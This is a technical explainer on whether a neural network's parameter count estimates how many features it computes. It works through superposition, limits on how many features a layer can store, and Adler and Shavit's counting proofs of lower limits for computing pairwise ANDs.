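# Parameter count as an estimate of how many features a neural network computes

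## Features, parameters and the claim that links them

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models describe them in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network computes or represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. A network can represent many more features than it has neurons, so its neuron count is a poor measure of how much it computes. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved limits for certain tasks with true-or-false inputs and outputs. In a later revision, they concluded that a network's parameter count gives a good estimate of how many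 features it computes.

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its width, n, is the number of neurons in it. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. P is the total number of parameters, and b is the number of bits used to store each one. A layer of n neurons that receives n activations from the previous layer has n² weights and n biases, or about n² parameters. Doubling n therefore roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The claim is that the number of computed features scales with the number of parameters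 rather than the number of neurons.

Some neurons each represent a single feature, but they seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard. The researchers think of a feature as a direction. French text, for example, shifts the activations of many neurons at once, in fixed proportions, and the size of the shift gives the feature's value. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, the error that other active features add when a later layer reads one feature.

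Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature. They considered three definitions and worked with one on which a feature is, roughly, anything that would have its own neuron in a large enough model. This difficulty bears directly on the claim because the number of features in a model, unlike its parameter count, depends on the definition used.

### Two features in one number

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in a single number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through this case. Let f₁ be 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 if it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. The network stores only the difference f₁ − f₂. A readout is the set of weights, with or without a threshold, that recovers one feature's value. Here ReLU(f₁ − f₂) is the readout for the first feature and ReLU(f₂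 − f₁) is the readout for the second.

| French (f₁) | Dog (f₂) | Stored number | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The readouts fail only when both features are active, because the two contributions then cancel and the stored number is the same as for an English text about cats. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on one input in ten thousand. Storing only f₁ and always reporting f₂ as absent is wrong on one input in a hundred. If p is the chance that each feature is active, the expected squared error over the two features is 2p² for the shared number and p for the number that holds only f₁, so sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

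The ReLU is essential for recovering the features accurately. A linear readout of f₁ cannot discard the −1 that appears when only f₂ is active. The stored number varies equally with both features, so the best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance in either one, however rare they are. With the ReLU, the unexplained share is p/(1 − p), about one per cent in this example.

Networks also learn to do this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into five numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features were made rarer, the networks began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, like f₁ and f₂ above, and later in other arrangements.

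All of this depends on feature sparsity, k, the largest number of features active on any one input. The two-feature code works perfectly when k = 1 and fails when k = 2. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero. A network with no zero weights can still have only a handful of features active at a time. The two kinds of sparsity are easy to confuse because the theoretical designs for computing in superposition generally rely on sparse weights as well, to keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron (*Compressed Computation*, 2025). Weight sparsity also complicates parameter counts. Adler and Shavit mention the conjecture that one can often delete 90 per cent or more of a network's weights without losing accuracy. If so, P could overstate the resources the computation needs by a factor of ten.

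### Storing a feature and computing one

Storing only f₁ − f₂ saves space, but a later layer cannot use that number to compute whether the text is in French and also mentions a dog. The difference is 0 when both features are active and also when neither is, so no further processing can distinguish the two cases.

A neuron that reads the two features separately can easily detect when both are active by computing ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. The layer has then computed a new feature, rather than only keeping values it received. Much of the theory concerns a large-scale version of this operation, called the pairwise-AND task, or 2-AND in the papers. A layer receives m input features and must produce m′ output features, each true exactly when two chosen inputs are both active.

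The layer must combine particular pairs of input features, and a thousand features make 499,500 possible pairs. A function family is the set of functions that one architecture must be able to compute, each with its own setting of the parameters. A network's description length is the number of bits needed to specify which of these functions it computes. The parameters must store those bits, because nothing else in the network can. A layer that only holds values for later use does not need to encode a choice of pairs.

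The results use order-of-growth notation. O(g) means a quantity grows no faster than some constant times g, and Ω(g) means it grows at least as fast as some constant times g. A tilde, as in Õ(g), means the expression also leaves out factors that are powers of logarithms.

Adler and Shavit proved that computing m′ pairwise ANDs takes Ω(m′ log m′) parameters if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, and hence Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons in square layers. They also showed how to build a network that does it with O(m′ log² m′) parameters when few inputs are active at once. Representing the m′ features without computing them can take as few as O(log m′) neurons, so the gap between representing and computing is exponential. Shi and colleagues warn that "capacity" has at least seven meanings in this literature, covering overlaps between directions, values that a readout can recover and functions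 that a network can compute. A large capacity in one of these senses is not evidence of a large capacity in another.

### Where the claim came from

The report by Elhage and colleagues was mostly about how networks store features. It also included one limited case of computation, in which small networks take the absolute value of features held in superposition. From this, the team conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks with sparser activity. The limits of such simulation remained unknown.

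Early in 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni posed the sharper problem of how few neurons are needed to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs. With Lawrence Chan, they developed this work into a workshop paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which describes a one-layer network that computes these ANDs with a small error. The saving was large but far from exponential. *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"* describes it as basically quadratic, meaning that about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, can do what would take m neurons in a network with one neuron per concept.

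Adler and Shavit started from this work. They supplied designs whose errors do not build up from layer to layer, and the first proof that no design could manage with far fewer parameters. The *Lay Introduction* calls the idea behind the proof arguably "obvious", since too few parameters cannot distinguish enough functions, but adds that making it rigorous for networks that sometimes err was hard.

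The abstract of Adler and Shavit's first version, from September 2024, gives the upper and lower limits but draws no conclusion about parameter count as an estimate. The sentence examined here came in a revision listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In that revision, they add that a network with n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, and conclude that their work establishes the parameter count as "a good estimator of the number of features a neural network computes". For a layer 4,096 neurons wide, n² is about 16.8 million and n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million. The actual upper limit is the second figure multiplied by an unknown constant.

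That closing sentence is broader than the theorems behind it. The theorems concern families of functions on true-or-false inputs, and they bound how large an architecture must be to be able to compute any function in the family. A trained model computes one function, and nobody has divided its inputs into m well-defined features.

In the same year, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a parallel argument in *Circuits in Superposition*, counting whole small networks where Adler and Shavit counted Boolean outputs. They considered T small networks, each with s parameters and its own task, and assumed that any one input uses at most k of them. They argued that one large network with Õ(kTs) parameters can then do the work of all T. The number of small networks that fit grows in proportion to the large network's parameters, whereas without superposition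 it would grow only with the neurons. They summed up the limit as "no superposition in parameter space", meaning that although activations can hold more features than they have dimensions, a network cannot carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters. Their reason was again description length, since every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify.

The original design had a mathematical mistake that let noise grow too much from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs the design and arrives at the same proportionality to parameters, though with a heavier penalty for the number of small networks active at once. The agreement with Adler and Shavit is encouraging, but both lines of work rely on the same counting argument, so they are not independent tests of it.

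### Three readings of the claim

Parameter count could be "a good estimator" of feature count in several senses, and the evidence for them differs a great deal. In the weakest sense, parameter count sets an upper limit on the number of features, because P parameters of b bits each can specify at most Pb bits of computation. A proof can settle this claim, given a definition of a feature and the number of bits needed to specify one.

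A cap may still be far above anything a network can attain. The next reading therefore adds that some setting of the parameters comes close to the cap, which one can show by constructing such a setting. For pairwise ANDs, the proven upper and lower limits on parameters differ by a factor of log m′, ignoring constants, which is about 20 for a million outputs. Theorists regard that as close, but it may be too wide a gap for someone who wants an actual number.

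The third reading is that trained models come near the cap, or at least fall short of it by a steady factor. Parameter count can serve as an estimator only if this reading is true. Similarly, the number of seats in a theatre limits the size of the audience, and one sold-out night proves that the limit is attainable, but we can estimate last Tuesday's audience from the number of seats only if the theatre usually fills to about the same degree. Neither a lower limit nor a hand-built network can establish that trained models behave this way. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote that real networks probably do not work exactly as their design does, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would favour it.

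Suppose one model has 8 billion parameters and another has 70 billion. If parameter count only sets an upper limit on the number of features, the larger model has room for more, but training may not have used that room. If trained models use a steady fraction of their capacity, the larger model computes nearly nine times as many features, up to logarithmic factors.

The difference between an estimate and an upper limit matters more for anyone trying to list everything a model computes, a project supported largely because of concerns about safety. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Suppose one finds 10 million features in a model with 10 billion parameters. If trained models of that kind were known to compute one feature per hundred parameters, the model would compute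 100 million features, and the list would be missing 90% of them. If we knew only an upper limit, the same list might be nearly complete, but we couldn't tell from its length.

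## Proofs about storage: how many features a layer can hold

Parameter count would be a very poor estimate of the number of features if any direction a layer can hold counted as a feature. A square layer of 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million parameters, but its activations have room for more than 10¹⁷ directions that are all within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the width n, so no fixed power of n, including the parameter count n², limits it. The limit on storage depends on how many features are active at once, how accurately they must be read, and the method used to read them.

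### Nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap of two directions is the inner product of the unit vectors along them. It is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n.

The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that any N points can be mapped into about (log N)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by a factor within 1 ± ε. Mapping the tips of m perpendicular arrows this way gives m nearly perpendicular arrows in far fewer than m dimensions. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety* that n dimensions therefore contain e^Ω(ε²n) directions whose overlaps are all at most ε.

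*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof that choosing the directions at random is enough. A coin toss sets each of a direction's n coordinates to +1/√n or −1/√n. The overlap of two such directions is the average of n random signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). Since m directions form about m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair's overlap exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−nμ²/2). If m is below e^(nμ²/4), this chance is less than 1, so some set of m directions keeps every overlap within μ.

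For 4,096 neurons and overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula gives 28,000 directions. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises this to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the width squares the number, so 8,192 neurons can hold about 780 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1.

The overlaps cannot all be arbitrarily small, however. By the Welch bound, any m directions in n dimensions, with m greater than n, include a pair whose overlap is at least

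√((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

When m is much larger than n, this minimum is about 1/√n, or 1/64 for 4,096 neurons. It hardly changes as m grows further, and is about 0.0156 for both a million directions and a trillion. The bound therefore rules out storage without interference, but does not limit the number of features.

The number of directions is limited when an arrangement meets the bound exactly, which requires every pair to have the same overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the limit at about n²/2 directions, or 8.4 million for 4,096 neurons. This is half the number of weights in a square layer, but it doesn't link storage to parameter count, because the limit applies only when the overlaps are exactly equal. By the coin-tossing argument, 8.4 million directions also fit with unequal overlaps below 0.125, and many more fit if the tolerance is a little looser.

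A version of the Welch bound covers readouts whose weights differ from the direction they read. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, scale each readout so that it returns 1 for its own feature. For m features in n dimensions, the average squared interference from one other feature is then at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), whatever the readout weights. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of this floor in all seven of their comparisons, while 40 sets of directions from published models lay between 0.6 and 20 per cent above it. Closeness to the floor therefore does not show that a trained network has learned to pack features efficiently.

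### Interference from several features

Different combinations of features can add up to the same point even when the features' directions are well separated. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. They place red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, which is as far apart as three directions can be. A dark red (red at one third strength) then lands on the same point as a salmon (red at full strength, green and blue at two thirds), so no readout can tell the two colours apart. If at most two of the three primaries are present at once, each point stands for only one colour.

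The simplest linear readout of a feature takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. If the feature has value 1, it contributes 1 to the result. Every other active feature adds or subtracts its overlap with that direction. In a wide layer of n neurons with random feature directions, each overlap has a variance of about 1/n. With k features active, the variances add up to about k/n, so the interference is typically about √(k/n).

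With 4,096 neurons and 64 active features, the typical interference is 1/8. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the readout counts a feature as active when the result is above one half. Interference has to reach four times its typical size to make an inactive feature look active, which happens about once in 30,000 readings. But if the layer stores a million features, about 30 inactive ones will pass the threshold, alongside the 64 active ones.

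Getting all million readings right requires a wider layer. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a width of

n = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough for random directions and any one set of k active features. Here ε is the largest acceptable error in a reading, and δ is the chance that at least one of the m readings exceeds it. In the example, with ε at one half and δ at one per cent, the formula gives about 9,800 neurons. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, their frequency came close to an estimate that treats the interference as a bell curve.

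### Reading every combination

Vompa's result is about one set of active features, chosen without regard to the directions. A stricter requirement is that the same directions and readouts work for every possible set of k features. Interference then can't be relied on to cancel, because among a million features, some k will have overlaps with a given readout that all share the same sign. An input that activates those k produces interference of at least about k/√n. For 64 active features and 4,096 neurons, this equals 1, the full strength of the signal.

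Garg and colleagues calculate the width needed to meet this requirement. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can never add more than ε. Substituting ε/k for μ in the coin-tossing argument gives a width of O(k² log m) for a fixed tolerance. This has an extra factor of k compared with Vompa's formula because it covers the worst combination of features.

A cleverer arrangement might conceivably avoid this price. The Welch bound cannot settle the matter: as Shi and colleagues explain, it shows only that a proof based on small pairwise overlaps needs a width of order k²/ε², and some other kind of readout could still do better. Garg and colleagues closed most of this gap by proving that any linear scheme needs a width of

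Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)).

The proof starts with an m-by-m table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to return its own feature. Because all the information passes through n neurons, the table has rank at most n, so every row is a combination of the same n rows. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and such a low rank cannot have only tiny entries elsewhere.

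If n is too small, this theorem applies to every group of about m/(4k) features, so each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some readout to pick up this much interference from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction, so an input that activates those k moves it by more than ε, and the scheme fails.

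Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not remove the limit. In the French-and-dog code, the ReLU improved average accuracy over inputs on which the two features rarely occurred together. But for on-or-off features that a readout must get right every time, a ReLU only turns a weighted sum into a threshold, and Garg and colleagues proved the same lower limit for thresholds. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar difference between typical and worst cases. With well-spread directions, their ReLU readout identifies randomly chosen active features when k is up to about n/log m, but it can identify every possible set of k active features only when k is up to about √n.

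### Reading all the features together

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers signals from few measurements, provides a way to read features that requires less width. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the method, called sparse optimization, selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that, with random directions, this method exactly recovers every combination of k active features out of m using a width of O(k log(m/k)).

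A linear readout measures each feature separately, so it cannot separate out the part of its reading that came from other features. Sparse optimization fits all the features together, so it does not count the same part of the activation again for features that overlap. The directions must satisfy restricted isometry, which means that combining any small number of them roughly preserves length. This prevents two different sparse combinations from producing the same point, as the red and the salmon did.

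The table gives widths that suffice to store a million features. The widths for sparse optimization come from the formula 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4, which *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) quotes for recovering a given signal with high probability. The linear columns allow an error of up to one half, which is small enough to tell 0 from 1, and the first linear column also allows a one per cent chance of failure.

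| Active features (k) | Sparse optimization | Linear readout, one set of active features | Linear readout, every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 150 | 220 |
| 10 | 240 | 1,500 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 7,600 | 550,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 2.2 million |

The last entry is more than the million neurons needed to give every feature its own. Particular constructions are guaranteed to work at these sizes, but smaller layers may also be enough. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the same formulas allow 227 active features with sparse optimization, 26 with a linear readout of one set, and 4 with a linear readout of every set.

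Storing more features takes comparatively few extra neurons. With ten features active at a time, going from one million stored features to two million takes about 14 more neurons for sparse optimization and about 1,100 more, an increase of 5 per cent, for linear reading of every set. In the linear case, a square layer would need about 10 per cent more parameters to store twice as many features.

The difference between the two kinds of readout also appears in experiments. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes scored below 0.1 for recovering 10,000 features, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the researchers trained them with the true feature values. Sparse optimization scored at least 0.83 at every size tested when it used the true feature directions, but it performed much worse with directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the activations.

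The linear widths are more relevant to a single step of a network, because each neuron in the next layer receives one weighted sum of the current layer's values. Sparse optimization, by contrast, requires repeated corrections for each input. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can make such corrections over several layers. Whether trained models do so is unknown.

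### Why precision matters

None of these widths is an absolute minimum, because with unlimited precision a single neuron could store every feature. Its activation could encode the values of a million on-or-off features as the binary digits of one number, such as 0.1011…, and a suitable readout could recover any digit. Real activations can't do this because they have limited precision and some noise.

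Shi and colleagues give an upper limit of (1 + 2R/d)ⁿ distinguishable states for n neurons, if each activation lies between −R and R and a readout can distinguish values only when they are at least d apart. An activation stored in 16 bits has at most 2¹⁶ values, so 4,096 activations can carry at most 65,536 bits.

How many features a layer can store in 65,536 bits depends on how sparse the features are. If they could be on or off in any combination, each would need its own bit, so the layer could store at most 65,536 features, a limit proportional to its width. But if exactly 100 out of a million features are active, specifying which ones takes only about 1,470 bits. In general, specifying k active features out of m takes about k log₂(m/k) bits, which grows at the same rate as the width needed for sparse optimization. So at a fixed precision, no readout can improve on sparse optimization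 by more than a constant factor.

All of these proofs take the feature values as given and concern whether they can be read back. They do not count the weights needed to read the features, or those needed to compute a new feature before a layer can store it. Each linear readout has one weight per neuron, so reading a million features from 4,096 neurons would take about 4.1 billion weights, some 240 times as many as a 4,096-by-4,096 layer has. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer contains only as many linear readouts as it has neurons, so it can extract only a small part of what the previous layer could store.

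## Proofs of a lower limit: computing features takes parameters

Interference limits how many features a layer can store, but even without interference, a layer needs enough parameters to specify the features it computes. For example, the parameters of a layer that computes a million pairwise ANDs must specify which pairs to combine and which output receives each result. Adler and Shavit derived their lower limits on parameters and neurons by counting the bits needed to specify this.

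### One architecture for a family of functions

The proof applies to any architecture that can compute every function in a family. Writing out all the parameter values in binary, one after another, gives a parameter string. The architecture is then a fixed rule T that takes a parameter string and an input and returns an output. If s(F) is the parameter string for the function F, the architecture computes the family when

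T(s(F), u) = F(u)

for every function F in the family and every input u.

Adler and Shavit place no restrictions on T, so a cleverer design cannot get below the limit. T can have any wiring, activation function and number of layers. It need not be a neural network, and the proof even covers rules that no computer could carry out.

Two functions that differ on some input need different parameter strings, because the same string always gives the same outputs. Suppose a network must compute French-and-dog, French-and-cat and French-and-horse on three numbered outputs, in any order we choose. There are six possible orders, but two bits have only four settings, so a network with two bits of parameters fails for at least two of the orders. In general, L bits have 2^L settings, so a family of N functions needs at least log₂ N bits.

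Adler and Shavit present this count as a message from a sender, Alice, to a receiver, Bob, because that form is easier to extend to networks that make mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the family and the parameter string for each function. They also number the functions.
2. Alice receives a message, which is one of these numbers. She finds the function with that number and sends Bob its parameter string.
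3. Bob loads the string into the architecture and runs it on every possible input. This gives him a complete table of outputs, which matches only one function in the family.
4. Bob looks up the number of that function and so recovers the message.

Alice has now sent one of N possible messages using only a parameter string. If most of the strings were much shorter than log₂ N bits, she could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible for the same reason that no program can shrink every file.

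By the theorem, almost all functions in the family need log₂ N bits. There can be exceptions because parameter strings may differ in length, and a few functions can have short ones. Short strings are scarce, so fewer than one function in 500 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. In a network with P parameters of b bits each, every string has the same length, so the condition is Pb ≥ log₂ N.

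These proofs don't set a minimum number of parameters for any particular function. An engineer who needs only one function can build it into the architecture and leave the parameter string empty. Some fixed tasks therefore need far fewer parameters than the theorem seems to require.

### Permutations and pairwise ANDs

The simplest family to count is the set of permutations, in which the network receives m features and must output them in a prescribed order. There are m! orders, and log₂(m!) is about m log₂ m − 1.44m. An architecture that can produce every order therefore needs Ω(m log m) bits.

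For the pairwise-AND task, Adler and Shavit fix a list of m′ different pairs of input features. The family consists of the m′! ways to assign their ANDs to the m′ outputs. Each pair has one test input, on which only its two features are active, so exactly one output should turn on. Bob can run the m′ test inputs to see which output belongs to which pair. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is Ω(m′ log m′). For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits.

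The argument does not assume superposition, so the limit also applies to a network with a separate neuron for every feature. The limit also does not depend on many features being active at once, since every test input has only two active features.

Because of the choice of family, all 18.5 million bits in this proof go towards putting the results in the right order. The list of pairs never changes, so every function in the family computes the same million ANDs and only their order differs. A permutation of a million features needs just as many bits, although it computes no new features.

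### Networks that make mistakes

Trained networks make mistakes, so Bob's table may not match any function exactly. If the mistakes are random and the network gives the right answer more than half the time on every input, Bob can run each input repeatedly and take the most common answer.

Permanent mistakes, where the network is always wrong on some fraction ε of the inputs (with ε below one half), are harder to handle. If all the functions in a family differ on only one input, a network with no parameters can get that input wrong and be right everywhere else, so counting the whole family would greatly overstate the bits needed.

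Adler and Shavit solve this problem by counting only a smaller family of functions, in which any two differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. Error-correcting codes work the same way to let a receiver recover a message after some of its symbols have changed in transmission. With 100 inputs and ε at 10 per cent, Bob's table has at most 10 errors. Any wrong function in the family differs from the right one on at least 21 inputs, so it disagrees with the table on at least 11. Bob can therefore find the right function by picking the one closest to his table. This means the parameter string must have about as many bits as it takes to number the smaller family.

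It remains to show that the smaller family is still large. For permutations of m′ items, one can build it by picking any permutation, discarding all those that differ from it in at most 2εm′ places, and repeating with what is left. Each pick removes at most m′!/((1 − 2ε)m′)! permutations, so one can make at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! picks. The limit on the parameter string is then

log₂(((1 − 2ε)m′)!) bits.

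For a million outputs, the lower limit is 14.5 million bits if the network may be wrong on 10 per cent of the inputs, and 8.7 million bits if it may be wrong on 25 per cent. The limit still grows as Ω(m′ log m′) for any fixed ε below one half.

These percentages refer only to the m′ test inputs, each of which turns on one output, rather than to all inputs with two active features. Ten thousand input features form about 50 million pairs, so a million ANDs cover only 2 per cent of them. A network that always outputs zeros needs no parameters and is right on the other 98 per cent, which is why Adler and Shavit restrict the inputs. Shi and colleagues add that, once errors are allowed, "almost all" refers only to the smaller family of very different functions.

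The restriction matters for trained models because training weights each error by how often the input occurs. If many combinations of features hardly ever occur, a model can get them wrong with little effect on its average performance. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for such a model.

### From bits to parameters

Dividing the number of bits by b gives the number of parameters. At 16 bits each, 18.5 million bits require about 1.16 million parameters, or slightly more than one per output. The general limit of Ω(m′ log m′) parameters assumes that b stays constant as m′ grows.

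Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show how much this assumption matters. They show that a network can memorize arbitrary labels for N inputs with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are not too close together. Their construction packs the labels of many inputs into the binary digits of a single weight, and later layers extract the digits for a given input. The network is only 12 neurons wide but very deep, and each weight needs roughly √N bits. If each weight is limited to a smaller number of bits, B, the network needs about N/B parameters, so the total number of bits stays at about N.

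On the test inputs in Adler and Shavit's proof, the pairwise-AND task is a memorization problem of this kind, with m′ inputs, each labeled with the number of the output that should come on. If the network may output this number directly, the construction by Vardi and colleagues needs only about √m′ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, plus one for each input feature. In the million-feature example, 4,300 parameters of 4,300 bits each would hold the required 18.5 million bits. Language models don't use weights that large, so it is reasonable to assume a constant number of bits per parameter, b. But an estimate of feature count from parameter count has to include b. By this count, a billion 4-bit parameters can hold no more information than 250 million 16-bit parameters.

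In a sparse network, the positions of the non-zero weights can also carry information, because different functions may have them in different places. The positions in a dense layer are fixed, so only the weights' values distinguish one function from another. Vardi and colleagues allow 2 log₂ U bits for the position of each weight in a network with U neurons. With 10,000 neurons this is about 27 bits, in addition to the 16 bits for the weight's value. The counting argument then requires only about 434,000 non-zero weights for the million outputs, instead of 1.16 million.

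This affects a conclusion in the abstract of the first version of the work, where Adler and Shavit wrote that any sparse subnetwork must have Ω(m′ log m′) parameters, however large the original network. That follows if the positions of the non-zero weights are the same for every function. If the positions can vary, each non-zero weight may carry about log m′ bits in its position, and the proof shows only that there must be Ω(m′) of them. The limit on the total number of bits is unaffected.

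The readouts must also be the same for every function, because Bob has to know in advance how to read the outputs from the final layer. If the readout weights could change with the function, they would carry part of Alice's message and would count as parameters. If they were not counted, a designer could leave the network unchanged and put all the information into the readouts, which may have far more weights than the network itself.

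### From parameters to neurons

The last step assumes that the number of layers stays constant as m′ grows and that each layer is square, with about n² parameters. The 1.16 million parameters then fill one layer of about 1,075 neurons, or ten layers of about 340 neurons each. Under these assumptions, the width must be Ω(√(m′ log m′)). Adler and Shavit's construction comes within a factor of √(log m′) of this width.

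To turn the result into a cap on features, suppose the width is fixed. The parameters can then hold O(n²) bits, so m′ log m′ can be at most O(n²). Near this limit, log m′ is about 2 log n, and dividing by it gives

m′ = O(n²/log n).

This was the first limit below exponential on how many features a network can compute in superposition. In this formula, n is the width of a layer, not the number of neurons in the whole network. Adding layers of the same width increases the number of parameters proportionally, and the limit rises roughly in proportion.

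The constant that the O-notation hides depends mainly on precision and the number of layers. A single layer of 4,096 neurons with 16-bit weights has about 268 million bits, enough to specify an order for about 12 million outputs. With 4-bit weights, the same layer has only enough bits for about 3.3 million. The simplified formula n²/log₂ n gives 1.4 million for this width, so it is a poor substitute for counting the bits.

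### The cost of labelling the outputs

The result changes considerably if the network must compute the right set of ANDs but can output them in any order. Adler and Shavit consider this unordered version in an appendix. The number of possible sets is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from the m(m − 1)/2 available.

Choosing a million pairs from 10,000 input features takes about 7.1 million bits, or about 442,000 parameters at 16 bits each. One square layer of about 665 neurons has that many parameters. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out computing more than two features per parameter. If the network must also deliver the results in a chosen order, the total rises to 25.6 million bits, 72 per cent of which is for specifying that order.

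The number of bits needed to choose the pairs depends strongly on the number of input features. Every row in the following table is for a million pairwise ANDs.

| Input features (m) | Available pairs | Bits, any order | 16-bit parameters, any order | Bits, chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,415 | 1.0 million | 5,100 | 320 | 18.5 million |
| 2,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 125,000 | 20.5 million |
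| 10,000 | 50 million | 7.1 million | 442,000 | 25.6 million |
| 100,000 | 5.0 billion | 13.7 million | 858,000 | 32.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 20.4 million | 1.27 million | 38.9 million |

With 1,415 input features there are only 1,000,405 pairs, so a network that computes a million ANDs needs parameters that specify only the 405 pairs to leave out, which takes few bits. With a million input features, the unordered task needs about 4,000 times as many bits, although the network still computes a million ANDs. So the number of features does not determine the number of bits, even for this simple task.

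Adler and Shavit distinguish two cases for the unordered task. If m′ is smaller than the number of available pairs by a factor that grows as a power of m, the task takes Ω(m′ log m) bits. The logarithm remains because each pair is chosen from a very long list. If m′ is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the available pairs, the lower limit is only Ω(m′) bits.

Allowing errors weakens the unordered limit further. The proof starts with 2m′ pairs, each with its own test input, and considers networks that compute half of them. As in the ordered case, it keeps only sets of pairs that differ enough from each other. Here, any two sets must give different results on at least a quarter of the test inputs. There are at least about 2^(0.18m′) such sets, so the parameters need Ω(m′) bits if the network is wrong on less than one eighth of the inputs. For a million ANDs, this lower limit is only about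 180,000 bits, or 11,000 parameters at 16 bits each, which is about a hundredth of the ordered figure without errors. The proof is meant to establish the growth rate, and a more careful count could improve the constant.

The ordered count suits a network's final outputs, which have fixed meanings. In a language model, for example, the output for the word "dog" has to be in the position for "dog". The unordered count is the better guide for features in the middle of a network, because we can rearrange them and change the next layer's weights to match, and the network will still compute the same function. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their limits may overstate how many parameters are needed for tasks in which order does not matter.

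But the unordered task has its own weakness as a measure of features. When exactly two input features are active, at most one AND is true, so without an order, the outputs show only whether the active pair is on the network's list. A network with a single output indicating whether the pair is on the list would need just as many bits. The proof therefore measures the information needed to specify the list, whether the network uses it to compute a million outputs or one complicated feature.

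### A suggested extension to language models

Adler and Shavit point out that a language model's architecture can compute a vast family of functions, from which training selects one. They suggest a way to estimate the size of this family but do not prove that it works.

Adler and Shavit start with a training text of r words and rearrange its words at random. Suppose that training the same architecture on any two sufficiently different rearrangements gives models whose outputs differ on at least a fraction 2ε of their inputs. The rearranged texts would then take the place of the functions in the earlier proof. Since r words have r! orders, Adler and Shavit suggest that the architecture would need Ω(r log r) bits of parameters.

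This count is too high because most words in a long text occur many times, and swapping one "the" with another leaves the text unchanged. With a vocabulary of V words, there are at most V^r different texts of length r, so specifying one takes at most r log₂ V bits. For a fixed vocabulary, this grows in proportion to r rather than r log r. For a trillion words and a vocabulary of 100,000, log₂(r!) is about 38 trillion bits, whereas r log₂ V is less than 17 trillion.

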